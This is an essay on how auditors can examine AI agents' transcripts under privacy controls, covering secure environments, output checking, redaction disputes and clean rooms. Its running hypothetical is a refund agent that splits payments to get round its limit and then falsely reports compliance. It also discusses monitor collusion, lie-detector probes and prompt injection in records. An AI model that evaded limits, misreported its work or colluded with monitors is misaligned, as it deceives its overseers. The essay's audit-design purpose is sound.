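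The refund audit seems to need two different bundles. Counting breaches resembles the first task, because the evidence is in what the agent did and the auditor mainly needs many records. Judging whether the agent was truthful is closer to the third, where one hidden layer helped more than thousands of extra transcripts. Goyal and colleagues obtained the hidden layers by replaying each transcript through the model that had produced it, so an auditor doing the same would need a working copy of the developer's model inside the secure setting. That isn't always possible. METR, for example, couldn't query the main model behind the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it.

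The lie detectors also did badly on kinds of lies they hadn't seen. They were trained on transcripts of models instructed to lie about simple facts. With full access and the most data, their average AUROC was 0.99 on lies of that kind but only 0.67 on others, such as a model falsely denying that it knew something. More training transcripts sometimes made this worse, probably because the probes became too specialised. A high score on planted breaches may therefore be weak evidence that a detector would catch breaches the auditor didn't imagine.

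AUROC can also overstate how useful a detector is when the cases it looks for are rare. Suppose a detector's scores for lies and for honest replies follow two bell curves of equal width, and the auditor sets the threshold to wrongly flag 0.1% of honest replies. A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 catches about 43% of lies, one with 0.90 catches about 10%, and one with 0.67 catches fewer than 1%. Real scores needn't follow such curves, but on these figures even the best of the three would perform slightly worse than the middle row of the earlier table.

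Goyal and colleagues worked with small classifiers and benchmark transcripts. They measured compute by the size of a probe, which doesn't capture the compute a large model needs to read long records. They name deployment logs as one of several resources that others could add to the method. Until someone does, their results are stronger evidence that the right bundle of resources depends on the question than of how many trajectories an auditor needs.

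### Computing power and tools inside the setting

Auditors can't do this kind of review on a remote desktop with statistical software. METR spent roughly $400,000 in free OpenAI credits over six days, or about $300 per transcript, on repeated analysis and experiments. OpenAI first let METR process 40 million tokens a minute and eventually raised the limit to 400 million, which METR found very helpful.

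The refund records would need much less. If each takes ten minutes to read, 600,000 of them contain about two billion tokens, and one pass at METR's final limit would take five minutes. One pass over the same number of coding agent records, at 300,000 tokens per run, would take seven and a half hours. Auditors need several passes because they revise their questions as they learn more. If an operator offered them only a few ordinary processors, they could in practice examine only a small sample.

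They also need software for organising the search, such as Transluce's Docent. As Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains, an auditor writes a rubric, and a model applies it to each transcript separately. A further step groups the results, for example by cause. For the refund agent, an auditor might use the rubric to check whether the payments on an order exceeded the limit and what the agent then reported. The groups might show that most breaches came from split payments and a few from misread currencies. The plan keeps the inputs, prompts and outputs of each step, so a second auditor could check how the first reached a figure. Transluce also provides tools for recording human judgements on particular runs and for refining a model's instructions until the model applies a vague idea like "cheating" consistently.

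Inspect Scout, from the UK's AI Security Institute, does similar work. The institute says it runs "scanners" over thousands of transcripts in parallel and includes ready-made ones for behaviour such as refusing a task. Auditors may want to bring tools they already know, and Transluce can use some of its own in its pilot at OpenAI.

Such tools depend on a capable model. Transluce's *Search and clustering* says Docent uses frontier-level models to evaluate rubrics. A tool that calls such a model over the internet sends every record it reads to the model's provider, which defeats the purpose of a secure setting. The model has to run inside the setting, or on machines the operator controls as tightly, and nobody outside should be able to retain its inputs.

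### Whose model should do the reading?

The audited developer's own model is the most convenient choice. It is already on the premises and probably very capable, and the records don't have to go to another company. METR used one, GPT-5.6 Sol, for these reasons, or at least because it had little alternative. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. METR saw no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but wasn't confident it would have noticed one.

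The developer also controls which records its model will process. Safety filters meant to prevent hacking at first interfered with METR's analysis, and OpenAI had to provide a version of the model without them. An audit of a serious incident may well trigger such filters, though a refund audit is less likely to.

An operator could instead install an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Nothing would have to leave the setting, and the operator could keep the same version for the whole audit. The model might be less capable than the developer's best model, but testing both on planted breaches would measure the difference. A rival developer's closed model would be harder to arrange, because either the rival would have to let its model into the setting or the audited developer would have to let its records out.

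Using two unrelated models is probably safer than looking for one that everybody trusts. OpenAI does something similar internally. In the discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, one of its researchers agreed that collusion between models was a concern and said that several monitors, including older models, check every trajectory. Suppose two reviewing models each miss half of the real cases, and a person reads everything that either one flags. Both models will miss 25% of the cases if their misses are unrelated, or 37.5% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. Using two models instead of one then raises the chance of catching at least one case in 600,000 records from 78% to between 85% and 89%. The person has to read up to twice as many records, which at these rates takes at most another 100 hours.

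The records can mislead any model the auditor uses to review them. A customer's message or an agent's notes might contain an instruction to ignore the rest of the file, and the model might follow it. Some of the planted cases should also test for this.

### Opening the records in stages

Even if a model can read everything, people should see only what they need. The operator could start by giving the auditor dummy records in the same format as the real ones, as OpenSAFELY does with health data. The auditor would use them to draft the rubric and write the code that links payments to orders.

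Next, the auditor would run the code on the metadata of the real records, such as payment amounts, times, coded order numbers, permissions and monitoring flags. For the refund agent, this would answer most of the first question without anyone reading Dana Whitlow's message. The reviewing model could then apply the rubric to the full text inside the setting and give the auditor short summaries. Likewise, METR wants investigators to be able to run a model-based classifier on training data to find out how often similar incidents had occurred, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

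The auditor would open full trajectories only after that, and the operator would log each opening. The log would discourage browsing, but the company shouldn't see it during the audit. The auditor should open the flagged records and a random sample of the rest, since otherwise the audit would depend entirely on the model's judgement. With about 600 flagged records and 1,000 random ones, people would read fewer than 0.3% of the 600,000. A separate decision would cover what the auditor could take out of the setting.

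The auditor, not the data holder, has to choose which records to open at each stage. In METR's investigation, OpenAI at first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Nobody could work out from this selection what share of the agents had joined the attack, because it left out many of those that hadn't. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts found by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR expanded and revised its report significantly as it received more data. If OpenAI had refused to provide the additional transcripts, METR would have had to publish conclusions based on the narrower set.

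## How are results checked before they leave, and can evidence about a single event pass?

An auditor's findings must pass the operator's output checks before they leave the secure setting. The rules for these checks come mostly from national statistics offices, which publish tables of numbers. An audit of the refund agent would produce some tables too, but its most important finding might be a single sentence in one trajectory.

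### Small counts, large shares and subtraction

The simplest rule requires each figure to describe a minimum number of people. If a table showed that two customers in a village had received refunds above €500, their neighbours could probably work out who they were. Of the 22 operators that Kavianpour and colleagues interviewed, seven used a minimum of five, two used ten, and eight varied the number with the study and the data.

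The choice of ten is partly habit. *10 is the safest number that theres ever been* (2007) explains that ten is popular because it is round and other organisations use it. But ONS staff once ran an analysis on random data, now lost, which suggested that the chance of exposing someone by comparing tables falls very quickly once the minimum rises above five or six.

A figure can meet the minimum and still reveal one contributor's data if that contributor makes up most of the total, which statisticians call dominance. Suppose 12 shops' agents overpaid a total of €20,000, and one large shop accounts for €18,500 of it. Anyone who knows which shop is the largest can closely estimate its overpayments from the total. The software in Preen, Albashir and colleagues (2022), *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*, tests for this in two ways. By default, the two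 largest contributors must account for less than 90% of the total, and the smaller contributions must add up to at least 10% of the largest, so the €20,000 total fails both tests.

Operators rarely worry about dominance outside business data, according to the *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023) from SACRO, a British project to automate part of output checking. Audits of agents would often concern businesses, so their checkers would have to worry about dominance more.

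The hardest problem to catch is differencing, in which someone subtracts one released figure from another and gets a third that the operator would have withheld. Suppose an auditor examines refund agents at many shops and releases two counts.

| Figure | Over-limit refunds | Meets a minimum of 10? |
|---|---|---|
| All shops | 12 | Yes |
| All shops except shop X | 11 | Yes |
| Shop X, by subtraction | 1 | No |

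The auditor may have had an innocent reason for both releases, such as leaving shop X out of the second because some of its records were incomplete. Kavianpour and colleagues give a similar example from health research, in which one release covers 26 patients and the next covers 27. Each release is acceptable alone, but comparing them reveals something about the extra patient.

Shop X's figure counts as a disclosure even though it names no customer. The Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026) defines disclosure as learning something new about a person or an organisation from released data. The figure could also expose a customer. If a neighbour already knows that Dana Whitlow got €140 back from shop X for her pram, which was more than the agent could approve, the neighbour would learn from the figure that hers was the improper refund.

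Rounding helps with this. OpenSAFELY's *Updated disclosure control guidance* requires researchers to round counts as well as withhold small ones, because other releases can expose someone indirectly. If the auditor rounds to the nearest five, 12 and 11 both become 10 and the difference disappears. But 13 and 12 would become 15 and 10, and a reader could still conclude that shop X had at least one over-limit refund. Differential privacy would also blur the two counts by adding noise. Both methods reduce accuracy somewhat. For example, reporting 10 breaches when there were 12 leaves out a sixth of them.

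The operator should also keep a list of everything it has released and compare each new request with it. This takes more work with every audit, and the list can't cover what outsiders already know. For example, a shop that had 11 of the 12 breaches can subtract its own and learn that the other shops had only one between them.

### Fixed rules and trained judgement

An operator can apply such limits as fixed rules with no exceptions, but good fixed rules are hard to write. Preen and colleagues illustrate this with zeros. A rule against zeros would block a table showing that nobody in a region earns more than a certain amount, which reveals something about everyone who lives there. It would also block a table showing that nobody born without a particular organ has had cancer of that organ, even though that zero was bound to occur and reveals nothing about anyone.

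Most British environments therefore use principles-based checking. The minimum count is a starting point, and a trained checker can allow an exception. The researcher has to show that the output doesn't disclose anything sensitive, that it is important, and that the request is exceptional, but the checker makes the final decision. SACRO's consultation found that exceptions came up most weeks at some environments and every few weeks at others, usually over small numbers or differencing.

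Green, Kendal and colleagues (2024), in *Setting up output checking processes*, doubt that fixed rules save much money. Junior staff can apply such rules without a discussion, but they say every service that uses fixed rules also makes informal exceptions, and so still needs trained staff. When the grounds for these exceptions are unwritten, the service may also treat researchers unequally.

Green and colleagues warn that checkers may have an incentive to protect data more than necessary, which deprives the public of useful results. A checker could be responsible for a breach after releasing a harmful table, but blocking a harmless one probably leads only to a complaint from the researcher.

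### Who checks, and how long it takes

Two staff members usually check each output. OpenSAFELY's checkers are experienced data scientists, but they still have to take a course and pass an exam, according to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025). In some environments, checkers look for identifying details and for data that a researcher has deliberately hidden, such as white text on a white page.

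The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) gives some of the few published figures on the workload. Between July 2021 and October 2022, the service received 447 requests, each typically with about five files. It answered 49% within two days and 91% within a week. Reviewers timed themselves on 75 requests, of which about 55% took less than ten minutes and about 95% took less than half an hour.

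Checkers may ask for changes, so a result can take longer than a week to be released. HBS (2026), the Honest Broker Service for health data in Northern Ireland, rejects outputs that break its disclosure rules or are hard to understand, and researchers must correct and resubmit them. According to SACRO, some facilities get so many requests that researchers wait ten days, although checking one output should take only minutes.

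Audit reports would probably take longer to check than most research. A checker can compare a number with a minimum in seconds, but must understand a passage from a trajectory to judge who might recognise themselves or a neighbour in it.

### What SACRO automates

The SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) software handles the routine part of the work. A researcher types the usual command for a table with "acro" in front of it. The software produces the table and tests every cell against the operator's limits, with a default minimum count of ten. If a cell fails, the researcher can suppress it, redesign the table or request an exception and give a reason. Staff then review the table, test results and reason in a separate viewer and decide whether to release the table. The reason given in the developers' demonstration, "Trust me, I'm a professor!", shows why a person still has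 to read the requests.

OpenSAFELY and four Scottish environments gave SACRO's developers feedback and tried the software on their own systems. *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, describes the most informative test, at the Grampian Data Safe Haven in Scotland. Staff there ran SACRO on real data from past projects, using files that researchers had already asked to release, and compared its results with those of human checkers. They concluded that SACRO was as accurate as a person.

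That is encouraging, but the account doesn't give the number of files or the error rates, and the test was part of the project that built the software. An operator would want to know how many unsafe tables SACRO and the human checkers each passed. The consensus statement recommends that operators test any such system robustly before adopting it and monitor the errors of both people and software.

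SACRO would be of limited use for the refund audit. The version that Preen and colleagues describe checks each table as the researcher produces it and doesn't compare it with earlier releases, so it would pass both the 12 and the 11. It also tests only statistics, so if a researcher attaches a text file, the software just marks it for a human checker to read.

### Taking out a trained model

Auditors may want to take an AI model out of the environment as well as a report. For example, an auditor who trained a lie detector like those of Goyal and colleagues on refund trajectories might want to reuse it at another company. But a trained model can retain parts of its training data, and an attacker may be able to recover them with the right queries. A detector trained on Whitlow's complaint could therefore carry traces of it to the next audit.

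GRAIMATTER, an eight-month British project, studied how trusted research environments could release such models. Reel, Cole and Jefferson explain that staff can't check a model by looking at it, because even a simple one is usually too big to view easily and its numbers don't show whether it would reveal anything. The project recommends that:

- researchers describe the risks of training a model when they apply for access
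- staff attack the finished model as an outside hacker would, to see what it reveals
- researchers use versions of training software that restrict the riskier settings
- operators consider other controls for models that aren't safe to release
- researchers, staff and the boards that approve projects take new training courses

Smith and colleagues report that environments have since used automated attack tools on real requests to release models. The tools could produce reasonable advice about models built from decision trees, but more complex models needed further work. Of the 22 operators in Kavianpour and colleagues' interviews, five allowed researchers to export AI models, eight prohibited it, and five would consider it.

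The risk also depends on how people will use the model. Green, Kendal and colleagues note that a model is safer if the operator can monitor and limit queries than if anyone can query it without limit. An auditor could therefore keep the lie detector in the secure setting and release only summary results. The report on the refund agent would rarely need the detector itself.

### A finding that rests on one refund

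Suppose the auditor's main finding is that the agent knowingly broke its limit on Whitlow's refund and then gave the shop a false report. The payment records show the breach, but the evidence that the agent knew is one sentence of its reasoning: "The limit is €100 per order, but the payment system checks each payment separately, so €90 and €50 would both go through."

A fixed minimum of ten would always block this sentence, because it describes one event. The usual ban on exporting individual records would block it too, since the operators Kavianpour and colleagues interviewed generally made exceptions only for data that were already public or that participants had agreed to share.

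Output checkers have little guidance on text. *Qualitative Data*, a web page for checkers, is by its own account "largely blank" because almost no guidelines exist. Green, Ritchie and colleagues, in *What are the output disclosure control issues associated with qualitative data?*, think universal rules are unlikely, since interviews, videos and court records may each need different protection. The US Census Bureau suggests that researchers remove names, places, dates and other proper nouns, but allows a direct quote if it contains no unique information.

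By that standard, the agent's sentence is easy to release. It contains no name, place or date, and the only details that might point to Whitlow are the two amounts, which the auditor could replace with "[two smaller payments]". Her own message, which mentions the newborn twins and the village bakery, would reveal far too much, but the auditor doesn't need to quote it.

A principles-based checker could therefore allow an exception. The altered sentence doesn't identify a customer, it's important because nothing else shows what the agent knew, and a request to release one sentence from 600,000 records is clearly exceptional. So evidence about a single event can pass, but only if the operator lets checkers use judgement.

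It would be harder if the agent had written, "She has just brought twins home from hospital, so I won't make her wait for a manager," because the details that identify Whitlow would also explain the breach. *Stewarding qualitative data* (Green, 2026) describes the same problem in research interviews, where the specific details that make people recognisable also give their accounts meaning.

The auditor could ask Whitlow for permission to publish these details. Green, Ritchie and colleagues mention psychiatric case studies, in which patients may agree to a higher risk that readers will recognise them. But someone would have to tell Whitlow that strangers had read her complaint, and publishing the finding would depend on her answer. Her consent also couldn't cover the courier driver's details or the developer's secrets.

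### Alternatives to quoting the record

If the auditor can't quote the sentence, they can report the refund in several other ways. The table shows how each might look in the public report.

| Form | What the public would read | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The agent recognised that the limit covered the whole order, and split the refund so that the payment system would accept it | That "recognised" is a fair reading of the agent's words |
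| Reconstructed example | In this invented case, an agent refunds €160 for a cot as €85 and €75, then reports that it kept to the limit | That something similar really happened |
| Coded finding | Limit exceeded: yes. Method: split payment. Limit stated in reasoning: yes. Closing report accurate: no | That the auditor applied each label correctly |
| Attestation | A second checker has read the original record and confirms the auditor's account | The second checker's competence and independence |
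| Confidential annex | The agent broke its limit on one refund and reported otherwise. The regulator has the full record | That the regulator will read the record and act on it |

A paraphrase is the simplest option, but it replaces the evidence with the auditor's interpretation. Green argues that redacting, paraphrasing or omitting parts of someone's account is a form of authorship. In the refund case, the choice of verb could settle the dispute, because "recognised" implies that the agent understood the rule, while "assumed" would imply a mistake. A paraphrase by an AI model needs particular care, because METR's reviewing models often adopted the agents' point of view.

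A reconstructed example is better for explaining how the breach works, and a developer could use it to test a repair. But an invented case can't prove that a real one occurred, and the auditor might unintentionally make the invented agent sound more deliberate than the real one. The auditor also has to change enough details to prevent identification, because Whitlow's neighbours might still recognise her if the new version only turned the pram into a cot.

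Coded findings work well when there are many events. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) compared a career-advice agent's conduct with its system prompt by coding all 17,930 turns of its conversations. Two people first showed they could apply the codes reliably, and the researchers then checked AI models against the human labels before using the models to code the rest. They found that the agent praised users in half of its turns despite an instruction not to flatter them. A reader can understand that finding without seeing anyone's conversation.

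The codes are less convincing as evidence about a single refund. If two coders agree on 95% of records, the labels are generally reliable, but the label on that refund could still be wrong. A table with one "yes" in it would also fail a minimum count, as the quotation did.

An attestation gives the reader a second opinion on the original evidence, whereas the second checker in a research environment judges whether a release is safe. Green, Kendal and colleagues advise checkers not to assess the quality of research, so an operator should probably assign the attestation to someone other than the checker. They also note that a second checker who sees only what the first has approved may become overconfident. The person who attests to the refund should therefore read the record and write down what happened before seeing the auditor's version.

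A confidential annex for the regulator preserves the most evidence. The regulator could read the agent's sentence, compare it with the payments and the shop's instructions, and decide whether the auditor's conclusion was right. But the public has to rely on the regulator having the staff to read trajectories and the power to act, and it isn't obvious which regulator would be responsible for a baby shop's refund agent. Even the annex should leave out the shop's password, Whitlow's card digits and the neighbour's name, because the regulator doesn't need them.

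These forms work better together. For Whitlow's refund, the best combination is probably the altered quotation, an attestation that the changes don't affect its meaning, and an annex with the original. If the operator blocks the quotation, the auditor could use a paraphrase instead, but should tell readers that more direct evidence exists and that the operator blocked its release.

### Protecting people or protecting the company

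If the operator's staff approve the altered quotation, they have already dealt with the risk to Whitlow. A developer that still objects must be protecting something else, possibly for good reasons.

The best reason to block the sentence is security. The sentence reveals that the shop's payment system checks payments one at a time, so until the shop fixes this, a fraudster could request a large refund in several parts. The auditor could leave out the clause about the payment system or wait for the repair. A permanent block would be excessive, because the danger ends when the shop fixes the fault.

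The developer might also claim that its model's reasoning text is a trade secret. Competitors could learn a lot by training a model on thousands of passages, but very little from one sentence about refunds. The claim would be stronger for a full system prompt, or for a passage that revealed an unreleased product. Trade secrets can also leak gradually, much like shop X's figure. If ten audits each quoted a different line of the same system prompt, a rival could piece much of it together, so checkers need to know what earlier reports have quoted.

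A developer may also have weaker motives for blocking a passage, such as avoiding embarrassment or a lawsuit. It could easily present either as a concern for confidentiality, and an outsider who can't see the passage would have trouble telling the difference.

Research environments have a milder version of this problem. Green, Kendal and colleagues note that government departments can be sensitive about results or about comments on their activities, and that some organisations ask to see findings based on their data before release. The guide advises environments to find out exactly what such an organisation is checking for, and whether it can refuse a release or only give advice. It recommends that the organisation only give advice, within a fixed response time. If the organisation wants a veto because it knows something the checkers don't, the guide suggests training the checkers in it.

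An audit needs the same separation more urgently, because the company requesting redactions is also the subject of the findings, as in OpenAI's pilot.

### Who may block a passage?

One solution is to let the operator's staff block a passage to protect people. The company could only object, and would have to persuade someone independent. The table shows how this could work for the most likely objections.

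| Objection | Who decides | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could recognise a customer | Operator's checkers | Change or remove details; block the passage if that isn't enough |
| The passage contains a working password | Operator's checkers | Remove it permanently |
| The passage describes an unrepaired security fault | Independent checker with technical advice | Remove the fault, or delay the passage until a set date |
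| The passage reveals a trade secret | Independent checker with technical advice | Remove the secret and put the full passage in the annex |
| The finding is wrong | Auditor | Correct any errors and publish the company's reply |
| The finding would damage the company | Nobody | Publish |

The company should put each objection in writing, stating the exact words it objects to, the harm they would cause and to whom, and the smallest change that would prevent it. Calling the words "commercially confidential" would not be enough. For example, a company would have a clear case for objecting to "the payment system checks each payment separately", but the same reason would not justify removing the whole description of the refund.

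The checker could then imagine a version of the passage that reflected well on the company. For example, the agent might have written, "The payment system checks each payment separately, but the limit is €100 per order, so I'll ask the manager." This reveals the same fault and about as much of the model's reasoning as the original. If the company would happily publish this version, it probably objects to the original because of the finding. The company might simply say that it would block both, so the checker should also look at what the company has already published. If it has printed its model's reasoning in advertisements, it can't easily claim that one more sentence is a trade secret.

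As Anthropic did with METR, companies could also agree on narrow categories of redaction before the audit begins, when they don't yet know which passages will embarrass them.

The independent checker shouldn't work for the company or the auditor, since an auditor may also be tempted to choose a more dramatic quotation than the finding needs. Few people know enough about both privacy and AI developers' secrets, so the operator may have to hire specialists. Green, Kendal and colleagues warn that a badly designed contract can encourage outside checkers to get through as many outputs as possible by rejecting all but the best. If the operator pays checkers by the passage, they could block a lot of evidence.

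Deadlines would stop a company from blocking a report by delaying its answer. ONS aims to check research outputs within five days and OpenSAFELY within seven, so a week seems a reasonable time for a company to object to a few quoted passages. If it misses the deadline, it should lose its right to object on commercial grounds. The operator's privacy check should still be required after a missed deadline, because Whitlow shouldn't lose her protection when a checker is slow. A delay for a security fault should have an end date, and the company should have to justify any extension.

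Either side should be able to appeal. HDR UK's *SAFE Outputs* already requires trusted research environments to provide an appeals process and recommends that they document their output checks openly. During an appeal the passage would stay in the secure setting, but the auditor could publish the rest of the report and disclose that the two sides disagree about one piece of evidence.

Whitlow couldn't appeal, because she doesn't know that anyone may quote her record. The auditor and the company might agree to publish something that exposes her, such as a touching message showing how kindly the agent treated a new mother. The operator's checkers should be able to block that too.

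## What can a commercial data clean room do for an audit?

Some of the refund auditor's questions can be answered with just a count, but the records needed for it are split between two companies. The AI developer has the trajectories, which show what the agent reported, and the shop has the ledger, which shows what the shop paid. Neither company would want to give the other its individual records.

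Advertisers often have the same problem. In an example from staff at the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, a newspaper wants to know whether an advertisement worked, and a grocery store has the sales records that would show it. In a data clean room, the two companies can count the sales to the newspaper's subscribers without swapping customer lists. Clean rooms became common in online advertising in the early 2020s, according to AdExchanger's *The FTC Thinks Data Clean Rooms May Have A Few Dusty Corners*.

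### How a clean room runs a query

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells one of these services. AWS's *Aggregation analysis rule* works through an example quite close to the refund audit, in which a manufacturer knows what it sold and one of its retailers knows what customers returned. The manufacturer wants to understand the returns, but the retailer won't hand over its customers' records. They proceed as follows:

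1. Each company links a table to the clean room and attaches a rule to it. Nobody can query a table that has no rule.
2. They agree on a matching key. Here both companies turn customers' email addresses into codes with the same formula, so a customer has the same code in both tables.
3. Each company lists the columns that a query may count, add up, average, filter or group by.
4. The manufacturer runs a query, for example for the number of returns in each state. The service matches the rows and calculates the totals.
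5. The service withholds any total that covers too few people. The retailer has set a minimum of 100 customers, so a state with 99 would be missing from the answer.

Afterwards both companies read the query log, and the retailer checks that the manufacturer asked only what they had agreed. The retailer also requires every query to match its table with the manufacturer's, so the manufacturer can't study customers it has no record of.

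The owner of each table chooses the minimum, which can be from 2 to 100,000 people, according to AWS's *Minimum aggregation thresholds*. If one company chooses 100 and the other 150, AWS applies 150 to any query that uses both tables. LiveRamp, which sells a clean room for advertising data, has similar settings. LiveRamp's *Set Dataset Analysis Rules* adds that, by default, a query fails if it would output a field labelled as personal data.

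Clean room queries can also return individual rows rather than totals. AWS's "list" rule, for example, returns a row for each match between the tables. Some services add hardware enclaves or multiparty computation to process data that even their own staff shouldn't be able to read.

### Matching the agent's reports with the shop's ledger

For the refund audit, the developer would supply one row per order, with a coded order number, the amount the agent reported refunding, and whether the agent said it had kept to its limit. The shop would supply the coded order number, the total it paid, and whether a manager had approved the refund. The two companies would need to make the codes with a secret key, because otherwise anyone could reverse them by encoding every possible order number. The auditor would join as a third member and run the queries.

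The shop should add up the payments on each order before it loads the table, because AWS's aggregation rule doesn't allow one query inside another. An auditor therefore can't total the payments on each order and then count the orders above €100. Without the totals, the query would compare the €90 and €50 payments with the limit separately and repeat the payment system's mistake. AWS's more flexible "custom" rule does allow nested queries.

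Suppose the results for one quarter are as follows, and each customer placed only one order.

| What the auditor counts | Orders |
|---|---|
| Refunds by the agent in the shop's ledger | 20,000 |
| Refunds that the agent reported | 19,900 |
| Orders that appear in both tables | 19,840 |
| Orders in both tables on which the agent paid over €100 without approval and reported that it kept to the limit | 130 |

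The auditor knows that the agent made at least 130 false reports, and neither company has seen the other's rows. By subtraction, the auditor also finds 160 orders on which the shop paid a refund that doesn't appear among the agent's reports, either because the agent never reported it or because the developer's table is incomplete. On another 60 orders, the agent reported a refund that the shop never paid.

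The auditor has to subtract because AWS's aggregation rule supports only queries about matching rows. Under the custom rule, AWS would still reject a direct query for those 60 orders if the shop had set a minimum on its order codes, because the answer would reveal which codes were missing from the shop's table. Subtraction gives the auditor the total even though it is below a minimum of 100, so the same differencing problem helps the auditor here.

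A minimum of 100 causes more trouble when breaches are rare. The service would return the quarter's total of 130, but if the auditor asked for a monthly breakdown and the true figures were 60, 45 and 25, it would withhold all three. If there had been only 12 breaches in the quarter, it would return nothing. AWS doesn't indicate in the output that it has withheld a result, so a blank answer could mean anything from no breaches to 99, or about one order in 200, and a careless auditor might report that there were none.

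Either company could also set a minimum so high that the service withheld every answer, so the auditor needs to settle the minimums before the audit starts. Even the lowest allowed minimum, two, would hide Dana Whitlow's refund if it were the only breach. AWS lets a table's owner exempt particular output columns from the minimum, and a shop could reasonably do this for a column that only counts breaches, since the count wouldn't identify the customers.

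### Approving a whole program

Databricks, a data analysis company, has the parties approve a program instead of setting limits on each column. The program is a "notebook", a document of code that runs from top to bottom. According to Databricks, up to ten organisations can connect tables to a central clean room, where they see one another's metadata but not the data. Databricks Labs' *Clean Rooms* explains that no party has administrator rights, including the room's creator, and that the service deletes all files in the central environment when a run ends.

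Databricks' *Run notebooks in clean rooms* describes the approval procedure. One party uploads a notebook and names the party that will run it. Everyone except the uploader has to approve it. Any change to the code creates a new version and cancels the earlier approvals, though reviewers can see what changed. A notebook can have at most ten versions. The party that runs the notebook can then read its output tables.

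An auditor could upload a notebook that totals the payments on each order, compares them with the agent's reports and sorts the mismatches by type. The notebook could also run an open-weight model to go through the closing reports, or even whole trajectories, and return only the tally. The auditor would then not have to rely on the developer to turn free text into a yes or no. Databricks lets notebooks run on up to eight H100s, Nvidia chips powerful enough for quite large AI models, though some of the ready-made software for this is still in beta.

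However, both companies would read the auditor's program before it ran, so they would learn what the auditor suspected. Either could reject the program or take a long time to review it. Ten versions also aren't many for an auditor who revises the questions as the evidence comes in.

A company can set the service to approve the auditor's notebooks automatically. That would solve these problems but remove the code review, which is an important protection for the data. If nobody reads the code, a careless program could copy customers' records into an output table. It would be safer for the companies to keep the review but agree beforehand on a deadline and on the grounds for rejecting a program, such as outputting individual rows.

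### What a join can count and what someone has to read

Clean rooms work best for questions where each company holds part of the evidence and that evidence fits in columns. The table pairs such questions with related ones that can't be answered by joining the companies' data.

| A clean room can count | Someone has to read the trajectory to find out |
|---|---|
| Orders on which the agent paid more than it reported | Whether the agent misread the limit or worked around it |
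| Refunds over €100 with no approval in the shop's records | Whether the shop's instructions were clear |
| Refunds that the agent reported but the shop never paid | Whether the agent knew the payment had failed |
| Customers who complained again after the agent marked their case as resolved | Whether the agent had promised them something it couldn't deliver |
| Disputed payments for which the developer's monitors had raised an alert | Whether earlier warning signs in the run should have raised one |

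A model inside the clean room could also attempt the questions on the right, but the auditor couldn't check the model's count against a random sample of records, because an ordinary clean room is designed to hide individual records.

### What OpenAI linked in its ChatGPT study

The best-known use of a clean room with an AI developer's records is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which examines how people in different jobs use the chatbot. AI models first sorted messages by topic, by whether they were for paid work and by what the user wanted. In the clean room, Chatterji and colleagues then related these categories to employment and education categories for a sample of users.

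In a study of how people use ChatGPT, an outside vendor held the data and the researchers could run only aggregate queries approved beforehand, according to *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT*, from Harvard Business School's AI Institute. The clean room returned results only for groups of at least 100 users, as United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* explains. The researchers could therefore see that educated people in highly paid professional jobs were more likely to use ChatGPT for work, but not what any particular user did for a living or had asked. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* confirms that the researchers didn't read users' messages.

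The clean room kept individual employment records from the researchers, but it was the automatic sorting that kept the messages from them. The study is therefore good evidence that a developer can link what happens in its product to someone else's data without its researchers seeing the rows, which is what the refund join requires. It is a weaker precedent for an audit, because six of the seven authors were affiliated with OpenAI and the study examined users' habits, not the company's conduct. A minimum of 100 does little harm in a study of how teachers or managers use a chatbot, but in an audit it could hide every breach in a quarter.

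Other companies have chosen much lower minimums. For *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Copilot, researchers worked in an "eyes-off" environment and took out only aggregate figures, each covering at least five users from five customer organisations. Microsoft's privacy and compliance staff reviewed the figures before the researchers took them out. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) linked each organisation's total use of ChatGPT Enterprise to its published accounts, matching companies instead of people. An audit of refund agents at many shops could match records this way too, if nobody needed to trace a particular order.

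### Letting outsiders ask the questions

*Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, suggested clean rooms as one way for AI companies to open chat logs to researchers without exposing users. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a similar 2026 pilot with METR and university groups at Stanford and Oxford, which Anthropic ran on its own servers using questions written by outsiders.

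Each research group wrote a fixed set of questions, and Anthropic's model Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations. METR's sample came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so it recorded an agent's work for real users. The researchers received tallies and descriptions of clusters of similar answers, but no conversations. The system dropped clusters that were too small. Anthropic's staff read every remaining description before releasing it, and redacted or removed 1.8% of METR's clusters. The researchers could publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic.

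The pilot left out business and API customers, so it wouldn't have covered the shop's refund agent. The pilot also showed how easily the wording of a question can distort the answers. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one even where nothing went wrong. It removed one of the Oxford group's questions entirely because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions. An auditor's question therefore has to allow for the agent having done nothing wrong. Asking "How did the agent get round its limit?" might produce 20,000 explanations even if the agent had mostly stayed within it.

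Anthropic also asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the results. In two weeks they identified nobody, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise its minimums substantially. Higher minimums make sense for research on how people use Claude, but they would make rare misconduct harder to find.

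### Are clean rooms private by default?

FTC staff warned in a November 2024 post that most data clean room services don't preserve privacy by default. Often both parties start with full access to all the data, and the companies have to choose and set up the constraints that protect it. A mistake in the settings can therefore expose everything. The staff added that a clean room is another place data can leak from, and that companies can use one to sell personal data more efficiently. Using one doesn't change a company's legal duties or its promises to customers.

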